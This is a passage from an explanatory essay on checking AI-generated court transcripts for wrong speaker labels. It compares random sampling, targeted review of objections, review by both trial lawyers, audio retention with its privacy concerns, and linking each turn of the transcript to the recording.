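Forensic experts take similar precautions with poor recordings. According to Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to the House of Lords, they typically start without information about the case, write several drafts and, where possible, involve at least two transcribers. In one recording, police thought the speakers were discussing drug weights, but an expert found they were talking about how much they could lift at the gym. Transcribing unclear audio this way can take 60 to 100 times its length, so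 a court could do it only for a few disputed passages.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much time a machine-made draft saves. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reported that starting from a draft could halve the time needed to transcribe a speech. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) reported that editing the drafts took longer than the fully manual process, and that even perfect drafts would have saved only about 4 percent of the time, because the editors still had to read everything. Software has improved greatly since then, so drafts need fewer corrections, but a reviewer still has to listen to the whole recording.

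### Why a small random sample isn't enough

A court that can't afford a full check might have someone compare 100 randomly chosen turns with the audio. Suppose that the trial has 3,000 turns and three carry a wrong label. The chance that the sample misses all three is:

(2,900 / 3,000) × (2,899 / 2,999) × (2,898 / 2,998) ≈ 0.903

The reviewer therefore has only about a 10 percent chance of finding even one wrong label. Larger samples help slowly:

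| Turns checked | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.004% |
| 500 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 30% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every wrong label in the sample, which the experiments on correction make doubtful. A random sample is still a good way to detect a draft with wrong labels throughout. If 5 percent of the turns had the wrong speaker, a random sample of 100 turns would almost certainly include at least one wrong label. But a sample with no errors can't show that the objection an appeal depends on is credited to the right speaker.

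It makes more sense to check the passages where the speaker's identity matters most. If a trial has 120 objections and motions, and each takes 30 seconds to hear with its ruling, a reviewer could listen to all of them in an hour. That review would have covered two of the three wrong labels in *Williams*. Also checking the start and end of each opening statement and closing argument would have covered the third.

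The reviewer could also play the first five seconds of each of the 3,000 turns, which would take a little over four hours. This would catch most wrong labels on testimony as well, but not a missing label. If a prosecutor's speech ran on under the judge's label, the first five seconds would still be the judge's. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice software in dentistry and other health care, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent, and missing labels are a similar kind of error. To find them, the reviewer could also play the end of every long turn, or have diarization software list the moments when the voice changes but the label doesn't.

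Checking part of a transcript can sometimes improve the rest. In *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets* (2025), Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues had people annotate only about 5 percent of a call, and a language model used those annotations to correct the transcript. The improvements were in words and names mentioned in the call, not in speaker labels. In a trial, though, one confirmed error in naming a speaker should prompt the reporter to check everything under the same label.

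### Review by both sides

The trial lawyers know things that an outside transcriber doesn't. Mr. Ortiz may remember that he objected, and he has a reason to look for the objection in the transcript. Mr. Lane has less reason to report the error, since it may help his client. Having both sides review it helps because their interests differ.

Memory limits the errors that trial lawyers can find, because they may see a transcript weeks or months after the trial. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, doctors removed about 29 percent of the errors that transcriptionists had left, even though the notes were the doctors' own words and half of the notes were signed within about a day. A second reviewer can still find errors that the first missed. When two of the study's annotators marked the same notes, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found.

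Reading several volumes is expensive, particularly for lawyers who represent poor defendants, and it could delay an appeal. It would be cheaper to send each trial lawyer a list of the objections and motions under that lawyer's name, with a link to the audio of each. Mr. Lane would find an extra objection on his list, and Mr. Ortiz would notice that one of his was missing. This check would not catch errors in testimony, or an objection credited to someone else if the lawyer who made it had forgotten it.

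### Keeping the audio and linking it to the text

Most of these checks depend on the recording. New Law Journal reports that Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, called for courts to keep audio so that people can check AI transcripts.

Storage space is a weak objection to keeping trial audio. One courtroom recorder from Martel Electronics fits 22 hours of four-track audio on a 32-gigabyte card. At that rate, an 18-hour trial takes up about 26 gigabytes, and a thousand such trials would fit on a few large hard drives. It is harder to keep the files readable and easy to find for decades as equipment and staff change.

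The privacy objection is stronger, because a microphone on the defense table can pick up whispers between a lawyer and client that the prosecution has no right to hear. Giving each lawyer a separate microphone makes labels more reliable but also makes those whispers clearer. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that organizations may want to turn off AI transcription for some meetings with legal counsel. A court can't stop recording a trial each time a defendant whispers to a lawyer, but it can give the defense a mute button and remove private conversations from the copies it releases.

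Recordings also reveal more than transcripts do about child witnesses, victims and jurors, including how they sound when upset. That is a good reason to restrict copies, but not to destroy the original. The court could keep the recording on its own system and let the judges and parties play it there.

Linking the transcript to the audio would make the checks much faster. Speech-to-text already produces a time for each word, so a program could store the time with every turn and play the recording when a reader clicks on the speaker label. Harrington and colleagues found several errors in CrisperWhisper's times, but playback could start a few seconds early to allow for them. The reporter's editing software would have to preserve the links, and the court would have to file an electronic version that includes them. With such a link at volume II, page 177, line 15 of the *Williams* transcript,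 the appeals judges could have listened to the objection instead of writing that it was "presumably" Williams's.
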